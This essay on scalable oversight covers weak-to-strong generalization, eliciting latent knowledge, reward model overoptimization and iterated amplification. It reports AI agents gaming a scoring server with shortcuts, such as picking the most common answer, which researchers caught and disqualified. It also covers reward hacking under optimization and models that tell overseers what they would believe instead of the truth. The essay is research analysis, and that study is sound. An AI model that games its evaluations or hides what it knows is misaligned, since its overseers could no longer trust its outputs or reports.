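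EleutherAI used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion, and found the basic effect on all 21 language datasets where its models left room for improvement. Most of its attempts to strengthen the effect failed.

A much larger gain came in 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was again to predict preferences between chatbot replies, with small open models as supervisor and student. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best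 recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, performance rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

This shows that a very weak supervisor's labels can be enough, at least on one dataset. But the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the share recovered, and the server needed the correct labels to calculate that share. A developer predicting considered verdicts would have to pay for every such label. The agents' freedom to test hundreds of ideas against the correct labels also helps explain why the results transferred so poorly to a larger model.

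Unfamiliar data also cause trouble. Jeon and colleagues trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs damaged in 19 ways, such as by blur or noise. In 11 of the 19 cases, the student did worse than its supervisor. They then used several supervisors at once and let the student learn how much weight to give each. This outperformed the other methods they tried by over 30 per cent on unfamiliar data. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without being given that information. The method only helps if at least one supervisor can label the new data reasonably well. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a related method that learns which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and notes that in earlier work students with weak supervision repeatedly did worse than models trained on correct answers.

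### From easy questions to hard ones

Slow verdicts will mostly cover questions that people can settle in hours or days, while the predictions we most want concern questions that would take far longer. This is a problem of easy-to-hard generalization, and two studies from 2024 found encouraging results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both. According to that summary, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions in the same field as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found this less dependable for models that write answers, but found that reward models trained on easy data could handle harder data. The reward model result matters more here, because a predictor of verdicts only has to judge.

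Kordi and colleagues doubted that "hard" in such studies had meant hard for a model. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of each question with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The formula is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with a model competing against a question. The paper sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Most of the gains were on neighbouring levels. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Human difficulty ratings, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps, had little consistent connection with how hard the questions were for the models.

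This criticism isn't decisive for slow verdicts, because a hard question there is one that takes a person a long time. Some questions that would take Alice five days may be easy for a model that has already read the sources. A study that grades difficulty by human standards is more relevant to those questions, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones they are.

The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on easier instances of a task improved on harder ones under every method except the plain version of training on given answers. The same paper found that training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when a procedure appeared in a different representation from the one in training. So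 a model may manage five steps after learning from three, and still fail when the material looks different. Checking a lecture with forty sources is probably a longer version of checking one with four, but the sample probably contains no shorter version of evaluating the distant future.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments, in which small models supervise large ones, may be too optimistic about people supervising AI. First, the large model had been trained on a great deal of human writing, including discussions of tasks like those in the test, so what it had learned may have been unusually easy to bring out. They partly answered this with an image model that was pretrained without labels and still did much better than its weak supervisor. Second, the large model had no special experience of small models' mistakes, whereas future models will have extensive experience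 of how people think and may find human mistakes much easier to copy.

Prediction also differs from these experiments in its target. In the experiments, success means using a supervisor's labels to get to the correct answers. To apply the results to Alice, we have to treat her fast judgments as the supervisor's labels and her slow verdicts as the correct answers. A high share recovered would then mean that a model trained largely on her fast judgments had come close to her slow ones. It would not be evidence that the slow ones were right.

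### The verdict or something that agrees with it

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information that it has but that its trainers can't check. For example, a model trained on Alice's considered verdicts about computer programs might be given a program with a hidden flaw that she would not find in five days. The model might use everything it has worked out about the program and answer that it is unsafe. Or it might work out what Alice would believe and answer that the program is safe. Researchers call a model that does the second a human simulator. If Alice was right about every program in the training sample, both kinds of model would give the same answers there, so scoring them on that sample could not distinguish them.

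In that line of research, the trainers are trying to avoid producing a human simulator. But a predictor of considered verdicts is supposed to be one, so for this program the accurate prediction is "safe".

People mostly want Alice's considered verdict because they believe five days of work would get her to the right answer. If she can't assess the program, they would rather hear about the flaw. A defender of prediction can reply that the target should be what Alice would conclude after a year with a team of security experts, rather than after five days alone. She would then find the flaw, and the accurate prediction would be "unsafe".

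The labels, though, still come from five-day deliberations. Where Alice would reach a different verdict after a year, a model that predicts her five-day verdict fits the labels better than one that predicts her one-year verdict. Training therefore slightly favors predicting the five-day verdict, and the method works only if the model doesn't learn to do so. EleutherAI likewise observes that weak-to-strong generalization in general depends on the student not being too good at predicting its labels.

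Students do copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if the students copied errors. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, however. On the language tasks, students trained on flawed labels also held information about the correct answers that their own answers did not fully reflect. A linear classifier trained on correct labels to read the student's internal activity was right 78 per cent of the time on average. The same kind of classifier scored 72 per cent on the model before it was trained on the flawed labels, and fully training the model on correct answers gave 82 per cent.

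So a model's internal state can contain a better answer than the one it gives, but extracting that answer this way still required correct labels.

A model might also learn a shortcut instead of the truth or Alice's opinion. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and one of them skipped the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On coding problems, the agents grouped solutions by which model had written them, since some models were right more often. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. A predictor trained on slow verdicts could find similar shortcuts by itself. If Alice tends to approve of lectures with long reading lists, the length of the list might predict her verdict quite well until lecturers start padding their lists.

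An ordinary test can easily miss all this. Suppose Alice's verdict differs from the truth on one question in ten. A model that always gives the truth will match her on 180 of 200 held-out verdicts, so it looks like an excellent predictor of Alice. Only the other 20 questions distinguish it from a model that actually predicts her. A developer should therefore look for questions on which the rival explanations disagree, such as programs with flaws that experts know about and Alice missed, or bad lectures with long reading lists. This is a practical answer to the third premise when someone can build such questions. If nobody knows what Alice has missed, no one can build them, and we have to guess which of the rival explanations a model is more likely to learn.

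At present, we might well guess that a model is not a human simulator. Shao's reasoning agents gave the right answer to a logic puzzle when they were supposed to reproduce people's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect this to change as models get better at predicting what people think. This approach needs models to get better at exactly that, so the worry about simulators grows as the method improves.

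### When a system searches for high scores

A predictor that has passed every test so far may still fail once a developer trains a system to score well on it. The answers in those tests came from people or from an ordinary model. A system in training will produce thousands of unusual answers and keep the ones the predictor rates highest, and some of those will rate highly because the predictor is wrong about them.

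Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using real people would have been too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters provided the "true" scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized for the smaller models' scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, the usual method. The other was best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

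They described the amount of optimization by how far the system's answers had moved from its original ones, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance has lost everything it gained. The researchers fitted this formula to results for up to a thousand answers and then found that it held up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d). Meanwhile the smaller model's own score went on rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no warning.

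Random error alone would not produce such a curve. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer predicted to be 4 points above average then has an expected true score 2 points above average. Searching harder would raise the true score by less than predicted, but would never lower it. Because the true score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have been of another kind. The search may have reached answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

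More data helps. The reward models hardly did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily after that. If each comparison took Alice five hours, 2,000 of them would take about five years of full-time work. Current models probably need fewer, since they start from much better ones than the GPT‑3 models of 2022, but Aouad and colleagues show that the returns diminish quickly. In their theory, the largest true gain that anyone can get from M comparisons is

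σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ measures how much the answers vary in true quality, K is the allowed divergence and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Optimizing hard on little data therefore achieves nothing and risks doing damage, and the sensible amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of M.

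Their experiments increased M from 600 to 300,000, and the best true score achievable with the reward models rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), which grows by only 40 per cent over that range. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the precise form is uncertain. They also took their "true" scores from a model and left tests with human preferences to future work.

The problem persists. Developers now often have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which looks harder to exploit than a single learned score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. The model's score from the rubric judge rose to 72 per cent, but its true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

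According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a developer needs a predictor that is accurate among the best answers, and average accuracy over all answers matters much less. A developer who can collect only a limited number of slow verdicts would therefore do better to run the search for a while, then have Alice deliberate about the answers the predictor rates highest. Two hundred verdicts on randomly chosen answers would mostly test the predictor on mediocre answers, which a search never ends up selecting.

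The developer can then add her verdicts to the training data and repeat the process. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain. Each round would also require another batch of five-hour verdicts. The developer could instead search less. Choosing the best of ten answers by predicted verdict gives a divergence of only 1.4, and true scores in these experiments were still rising at such low levels. The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for a developer who accepts modest gains, but it fails for one who wants to raise the predicted score as high as possible.

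### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

The last premise would make up for weaknesses in the others. If a model's confidence dropped whenever its predictions were unreliable, a developer could ignore those predictions or hold a real deliberation instead.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that confidence matches success on average. Suppose a model makes a hundred predictions with 90 per cent confidence. Ninety concern familiar questions and are all correct, while ten concern unfamiliar questions and are all wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated over the hundred, even though its confidence is completely misleading on the unfamiliar questions.

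In the 2018 format, the verdict is itself a probability, so a prediction of 50 per cent is ambiguous. It could mean that Alice would study the question for five days and remain undecided, which is a useful finding about a hard question. It could also mean that the model rates verdicts of 0 and 100 as equally likely, which is a reason to ask Alice. A model trained to minimize squared error gives the same number in both cases, so a developer would need it to report a range of likely verdicts as well.

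Some of the methods that improve accuracy may make calibration worse. On language tasks, the most successful method Burns and colleagues tried made the student more confident when it disagreed with its labels. Xu and colleagues find that concentrating the student's predictions on fewer answers can help it outperform its supervisor. Neither result shows that calibration suffers, but a developer who used these methods would have to check the model's confidence before treating it as a probability.

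Agreement between several models might be a better sign that an answer is right than the confidence of one model, but it isn't enough to rule out a mistake. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random starting points, and found that their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. When such models give different answers, they can't all be right, so disagreement is a good reason for caution. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, and most groups of Shao's reasoning agents agreed on the wrong cards in the reworded logic puzzle. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies that learned from much the same text may share some of them too.

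In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably estimate a model's errors on new material without labels. With some labels, a developer could test this fairly directly by leaving whole subjects, say medicine and local history, out of the training data and comparing the model's confidence with its success on verdicts from those subjects alone. The random split of 2018 couldn't provide this test. Fifty verdicts per subject would take 250 hours and give only a rough answer. If the model's confidence were 90 per cent on all fifty, a true success rate of 82 per cent would be hard to distinguish from 90. A drop to 50 per cent would be obvious, and the developer would then know not to trust the model's confidence on the next new subject either.

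## Building a slow judgment out of short ones

When nobody can trust a predictor on a new subject, people have to actually deliberate, and a developer can arrange only a few such deliberations. Construction is meant to reduce the effort each one takes. It approximates an ideal that nobody could carry out, and it is easier to understand if we start with that ideal.

### An oracle that gives Alice's own answers

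Suppose Alice has a few days to answer a question Q. She may think, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She also has an oracle J, which immediately answers any question. Christiano writes R[Q; J] for the answer Alice gives at the end, and R[J] for the collection of answers she would give to all possible questions. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because Alice can always repeat the oracle's answer, and can often do better by asking it several related questions and comparing the answers.

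So far J could be any oracle, good or bad. Christiano then picks out an oracle for which

J = R[J].

For every question, this oracle, J, gives exactly the answer that Alice would give after consulting it for a few days. More reflection of the same kind would not change her answers, and Christiano calls such a J her considered judgment. It is a considered verdict in the sense used so far, except that the deliberation includes an impossible helper. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be randomized.

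Christiano's chess example shows that this definition can produce very good answers, even though it looks circular. Let Q be whether White can force a win from a certain position. Alice is a weak player. If it is White's turn, she lists the legal moves, perhaps thirty of them, and asks the oracle whether White can force a win after each one. She answers yes if the oracle says yes for any of them. If it is Black's turn, she answers yes only if the oracle says that White can force a win after every legal move. If the game is over, she doesn't need the oracle, and she answers yes if Black is in checkmate and no otherwise. Alice is right about the current position as long as the oracle is right about the positions one move ahead.

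Suppose Alice starts with an oracle that answers no to every question, and we keep replacing it with her own answers. The first replacement identifies checkmates. The second also identifies positions where White can mate in one move, the third adds positions where Black cannot avoid such a mate, and the fourth adds mates in two. Chess has a finite number of positions, so eventually a replacement changes nothing and J = R[J]. The oracle then identifies every position that White can win by force, though Alice only had to know the rules and check each move.

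Chess also shows how the definition can go wrong. Suppose that in position A every move loses for White except one, which leads to position B, and that Black's only legal move in B leads back to A. The players will repeat these moves until the game is drawn. But an oracle that calls both positions wins for White is consistent, since each is a win if the other is. An oracle that calls neither a win is also consistent, so the condition J = R[J] doesn't determine which oracle is right. Alice can fix this by asking whether White can win within forty moves, and then asking the oracle only about wins within thirty-nine.

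The oracle also can't supply evidence that nobody has. Alice's considered judgment of exactly how much Mars weighs is limited by the measurements she can get in a few days. If someone asks her what to do next, her best answer may be to run an experiment.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano also describes this ideal as a chain of people. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation contains itself, as the process does. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment".

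Rafael Harth points out in the comments that HCH is a family of processes, because the result depends on who the person is and how long each copy gets to think. Copies of Alice with an hour each might reach a different verdict from copies of Bob with a day each.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the chain could end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the copy inside the machine will do the same, and nobody will do any work. If Hugh doesn't ask, he has no use for the machine. The commenter Vaniver replied that whether the chain ends depends on Hugh's strategy. Hugh should answer a question himself if he can. If it is too complicated, he should divide it into smaller questions, put each to a copy, and combine the answers.

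Suppose Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from three smaller results, A, B and C. He gives each to a copy. The copy working on A finds that it would follow from three still smaller results, and passes those on. One of these is easy, so the copy who receives it writes out a proof and hands it back, though a copy who gets stuck can say so instead. Once the other proofs arrive, the copy working on A can prove it. Hugh can also send each question with the list of questions that led to it, so that a copy who is trying to prove C as a step toward A, and finds that C depends on A, will notice the circle.

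In symbols, let HCH₀(Q) be Alice's answer without any help, and let

HCHₙ(Q) = R[Q; HCHₙ₋₁].

Each level consults only the level below, so the process always ends. HCH without a depth limit is whatever these answers converge to as n grows, if they converge.

Kennaway also objected that Hugh would only get the answer he could have worked out alone, just faster. That is true for chess, but speed is the whole benefit, since Alice would die long before she could check every line of play herself. For other questions, HCH may not even reach the answer Hugh would have reached alone, because someone who works on a problem for ten years learns things that change how they see it, whereas every copy starts afresh and stops after a day.

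A commenter called cousin_it imagined a more alarming case than the chess players who go round in circles, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to every question. If every copy gave that answer, HCH would be consistent. paulfchristiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution when questions don't reduce to smaller ones, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Limiting the number of levels rules out solutions supported only by themselves. But it wouldn't stop one copy from misleading the copy above, so Alice would still have to read her helpers' answers critically.

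### A billion days of work for one answer

The same commenter asked what HCH could achieve with limited resources, and suggested one day of thinking per person, ten questions each to the next level, and ten levels in total. The person at the top consults ten others, who consult a hundred, who consult a thousand. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about 3 million person-years. That is a day's work from roughly one in seven of the people now alive, and it answers a single question. In general, b questions each and L levels require (b^L − 1)/(b − 1) people, so an eleventh level would make the answer ten times as expensive.

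paulfchristiano guessed that a tree of this size might "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass each other pointers, meaning references to documents too long to copy out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. His questioner was one of them. A day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus, cousin_it replied, and asked what the people at each level would actually be doing.

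Nobody can hire all the people in the tree, and automating only the simplest jobs wouldn't help much. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level, but if a program replaced all of them, the remaining work would still take 111 million person-days. Alice needs a model that can stand in for a helper and everyone below that helper. With ten calls to such a model, she could answer the top question in a day.

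### Training a model to replace the tree

Iterated amplification is an algorithm for producing such a model, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give a detailed version. They call the person H and the model X. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a question Q from a large collection.
2. H writes a subquestion and X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of turns. Then H answers Q.
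3. Train X to give H's answer to Q directly, without the subquestions.
4. Go back to step 1 with the improved X.

Step 2 is amplification, because H does better with X's help than either would alone. Step 3 is distillation, because it turns a slow process with many steps into a fast one.

At the start X answers at random, so H can only settle questions that don't require X's help. X learns to answer those. H can then use X's answers to settle slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. If the training works perfectly, X imitates n levels of the tree after n rounds.

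*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates this with multiplication. The model can already add, and it learns single-digit products and multiplication by ten. People also show it how to split harder products into easier ones. For example, it can split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, then add 80 and 56 to get 136. After training on many such results, it can give 136 directly. It can then work up to larger products. For 384 × 19 it needs 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and once it has learned products of that size, it can add 5,700 and 1,596 to get 7,296.

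Training in rounds takes far less human work than building the full tree, because each round reuses what the model learned in the last one. Suppose Alice answers 5,000 questions in each of ten rounds and spends a day on each question. That comes to 50,000 person-days, or about 137 years of work. The full tree would take more than 20,000 times as much work to produce one answer, while the trained model can answer any number of questions. Nobody knows whether 5,000 questions a round would be enough when each question takes a person a day.

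H doesn't have to split questions efficiently. As Christiano and colleagues point out, ten copies of X working together only need to do a little better than one copy, because any improvement gives X something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so the method can handle questions whose parts depend on each other. H may also be able to split a question without reading all the material it covers. To find out what could go wrong with the design in a hundred-page document, for example, H can ask about the risks in each chapter and read only the answers.

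The finished model doesn't have to split questions. The subquestions were used to produce training data, and the model can reach the same answers by other methods, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This makes it fast, but it leaves no record of how it reached an answer. A user who wants to see the reasoning has to run the slow version again.

Evans and colleagues note that a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when trained on correct answers, and that in general no single step can replace an exponentially large tree. A single step may still give a useful approximation of the tree, and the best evidence for that comes from board games.

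### How AlphaGo Zero does something similar

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind (2017), which built it, reports that the program learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

Christiano describes the method in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero learns to look at a board and quickly suggest promising moves and predict who will win. Before it plays a move, it runs a 1,600-step search through possible continuations, using the quick suggestions to choose which ones to try and the quick predictions to evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually finds a better move than the program would have suggested without it. Training then teaches the program to suggest the better move immediately, which improves the next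 search, and the cycle repeats.

In iterated amplification, X corresponds to the quick suggestions, and Alice working with copies of X corresponds to the search. Both systems use a fast model many times to get a better answer than it could give in one step, then train the fast model to give that better answer directly.

But every game of Go has a winner, and a reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that this keeps the program's training grounded in reality. Even two players who move at random will produce a winner, so the program gets accurate information about winning from its first game. A question about transport policy has no final score, so if Alice combines her subanswers badly, X will learn her bad answer and nothing outside the process will correct it. Another reader suggested that the easiest questions provide the grounding, because Alice answers them without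 help from X. They do, but only indirectly for a question ten levels up.

A method that needs a score can't be used on questions that don't have one. Christiano and colleagues say that their method differs from AlphaGo's mainly in having no external objective, and that working without one is its purpose. X has to learn what counts as a good answer from how the person combines the parts. Christiano also sees a safety advantage. A powerful search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world could do things that nobody wants, but he hopes that a well-meaning system that improves by thinking for longer will stay well-meaning as it gets smarter.

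### Taking apart the Romney claim

Alice went from 50 per cent to 0 on Mitt Romney's claim to have cut the government of Massachusetts, and checking that claim is an example of what the person in step 2 has to do. PolitiFact investigated it at the time, and Jacobson (2012) obtained figures from two research groups in the state and interviewed six people for *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*. Alice could divide the same work into short jobs for eight helpers.

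| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did Romney say he had cut? | The state's government and its spending |
| Which budgets could he influence? | Half of fiscal 2003, all of 2004 to 2006, and half of 2007 |
| How much did the state spend just before that period, and at the end of it? | $22.47 billion in 2002 and $27.92 billion in 2007, a rise of about 24% |
| What was the change after inflation? | A fall of about 0.3% |
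| What was the change as a share of income earned in the state? | A rise of 0.13 percentage points |
| Do the results change if we compare 2003 with 2006? | No: up 14% in dollars, down 0.4% after inflation, up 0.01 points as a share of income |
| Did Romney mention inflation or income? | No |
| Who controlled the budget? | Mostly a Democratic legislature, which could override his vetoes |

Several of these jobs would split into smaller ones. To find out what the state spent, one helper could look for a reliable source, two others could each read off one year's figure, and a fourth could work out the percentage.

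Alice now has to combine the answers. Spending rose a lot in dollars but fell very slightly after adjusting for inflation, so Romney's claim is just about true on the adjusted measure. Alice can't work out which measure to use from the budget figures. Jacobson chose unadjusted dollars because Romney had said without qualification that he cut spending. He also thought it was a stretch for Romney to take full credit for a budget that the legislature had rewritten, and rated the claim false.

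The verdict depends on that choice of measure, and a different set of subquestions could have hidden the choice. If Alice had asked only how spending changed after adjusting for inflation, the answer would have been correct and she would probably have accepted the claim. Answers can also mislead by being too short. A helper who reported only "it fell", without the 0.3 per cent, would have made the fall sound much more important than it was.

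Anyone can draw up such a list with Jacobson's article in front of them, but Alice would have to do it before she knew that the choice of measure mattered. She could get some help by first asking one helper what a fact-checker should look into, or asking another to look for a measure by which Romney is right.

### Five puzzles and a script

Christiano and colleagues tested their algorithm on five kinds of mathematical puzzle, not on anything like the Romney claim. They wrote a script to do the person's job of splitting up each question. They could also calculate the true answers to these puzzles, so they could train an ordinary model on those answers and see whether X did as well without them.

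| Puzzle | Example of a question | How the script splits it | Times the script was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where does this item end up after 13 identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half the shuffles, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of this variable, defined by two earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
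| Pattern sums | What do all the entries that match 0??1?? add up to? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Clusters | What is the label of the cluster that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Find the first stop, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

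The largest versions of the shuffling puzzle had 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, the script queries X for its place after six, queries X again for where an item in that place would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. Early in training, X can't answer queries about six shuffles. It first learns to handle two or three, which the script can work out by looking up single shuffles. X can then handle four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and eventually up to 63 in one step.

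The script can always get a correct answer to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle puts an item or whether two points have a direct link. X learned without seeing the true answers to hard questions, but it could build on these reliable ones. For the Romney claim, the equivalent would be budget figures that are always correct.

Although the script was cheap to run, it represented a person whose time is expensive, so the researchers used it as little as they could. They trained a second model, H′, to imitate how the script chose subquestions and combined the answers. H′ and X then produced X's training examples together. The script still had to supply new examples for H′ throughout training, because X kept improving and H′ had to learn how the script would respond to better answers.

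On all five puzzles, X performed nearly as well as the model trained on the true answers, and at worst learned modestly more slowly. Producing its own examples roughly doubled the computation per question, far less than the twentyfold slowdown Evans wanted to avoid.

The ordinary model needed tens of millions of true answers. The script had to split questions 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. If a person took five minutes each time, 24,000 splits would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic questions to need far more examples, because imitating a person who splits up questions in English is much harder than imitating a short script. They still think this would take less effort than learning the whole task from examples, since splitting a question is easier than answering it alone.

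One of the scripts breaks Vaniver's rule that each new question should be smaller. Its task is to find the first stop on the way from one point to another, and it begins by asking X that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by choosing a neighbouring point at random. If both are possible first stops, it asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the nearer one. In HCH this would never end, because every copy would hand the same question to the next. In training it works because the question goes to the current model, which answers immediately, however badly, and the script only has to improve on that answer. The useless chess oracle improved in the same way each time Alice's answers replaced it.

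### From puzzles to human questions

In the experiments on these puzzles, X didn't reinforce its own mistakes until it was confidently wrong about everything, even though it had no outside score to learn from and the answers it imitated kept changing. This had been a serious worry about the algorithm, because the model learns from answers it helped to produce. The result is good evidence that, given a sound method of splitting questions, a model can be trained to answer hard ones.

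The experiments are not evidence that people have a method for splitting up the questions they care about. Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles that a short program can split, and wrote the program themselves. They say their results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they can. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains that using people would have introduced complications, so the company had not yet tried it. The researchers aimed to match the results of ordinary training with less information, not to improve on them.

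The puzzles were also unusually uniform. Evans and colleagues note that each model learned only one kind of puzzle, and that the script split each problem into smaller versions of the same problem. The Romney claim splits into different tasks, and one model has to be good at all of them. It has to find budget figures, do some arithmetic, interpret a politician's words and judge who deserves the credit.

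The model also has to be trained on the subquestions. In the experiments, the researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion the script might produce was reasonably likely to appear among them. If a developer started with a collection of political claims, Alice would keep asking about things that weren't in it, such as what Massachusetts spent in 2004. Someone would have to add those subquestions, then the subquestions they lead to, and decide how much of the training each kind should get.

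For the most important questions, there would be nothing to compare the result with. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see how the designs turn out would take a developer about ten years for each piece of data. The person in the process can ask about routes, building costs, delays and disruption, and split each of these further. At the end they still have to decide how much a faster journey for some passengers is worth compared with a cheaper system for everyone. X is supposed to learn this from how the person decides. The puzzles couldn't test whether X can learn this, because none of them involves weighing one good thing against another.

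In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no published research that had applied the algorithm to questions in ordinary language. Language models have since made part of it much easier to try, because they can write subquestions without thousands of examples from a person. EleutherAI used decomposition to get GPT‑3 to do arithmetic tasks it otherwise couldn't. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes a way of prompting a model to split a question, answer each part in a fresh context that contains only the subquestion, as with Alice's helpers, and then combine the answers. But this is only amplification, with no distillation afterwards.

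## What construction has to assume

The Romney claim was easy to break into smaller questions because Jacobson had already worked out what mattered. When nobody has done that, construction depends on three premises. The question has to split into parts that people can answer without knowing the whole. The people answering have to be competent enough that extra steps improve the answer. And the process has to remove mistakes faster than new ones appear.

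The mathematical puzzles could hardly test these assumptions, because Christiano and colleagues used a script that always split a puzzle correctly and always answered the simplest questions correctly. The evidence comes from people and models working on parts of messier problems, and much of it is several years old.

### Ten minutes on someone else's problem

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve math problems in relay between September and November 2018. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose questions need both some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write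 one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Most of the problems in the experiment would have taken one player working alone between 20 and 90 minutes.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. Many of the failures may be unfinished work, since the players spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 problems had more than five players. The players were also new to relay, and nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone, so Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay was probably less efficient.

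How the attempts failed is more informative than how many failed. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours in total on one problem. One line of their program set a value wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and each player's ten minutes wasn't enough for that. Another player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress on jobs that made sense by themselves, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

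Construction needs tasks like the primality test and gets stuck on ones like finding the bug. The relay format also made the work harder than necessary, because each player inherited all the earlier players' notes instead of a single self-contained subquestion. In 2019 Ought moved to software that arranged the work as a tree and showed each person only one question.

### Judging one step of an argument

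Ought (2020) used this kind of arrangement to test whether people could judge an argument without any of them reading all of it. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and said how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the process accepted a claim only if every step passed.

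| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

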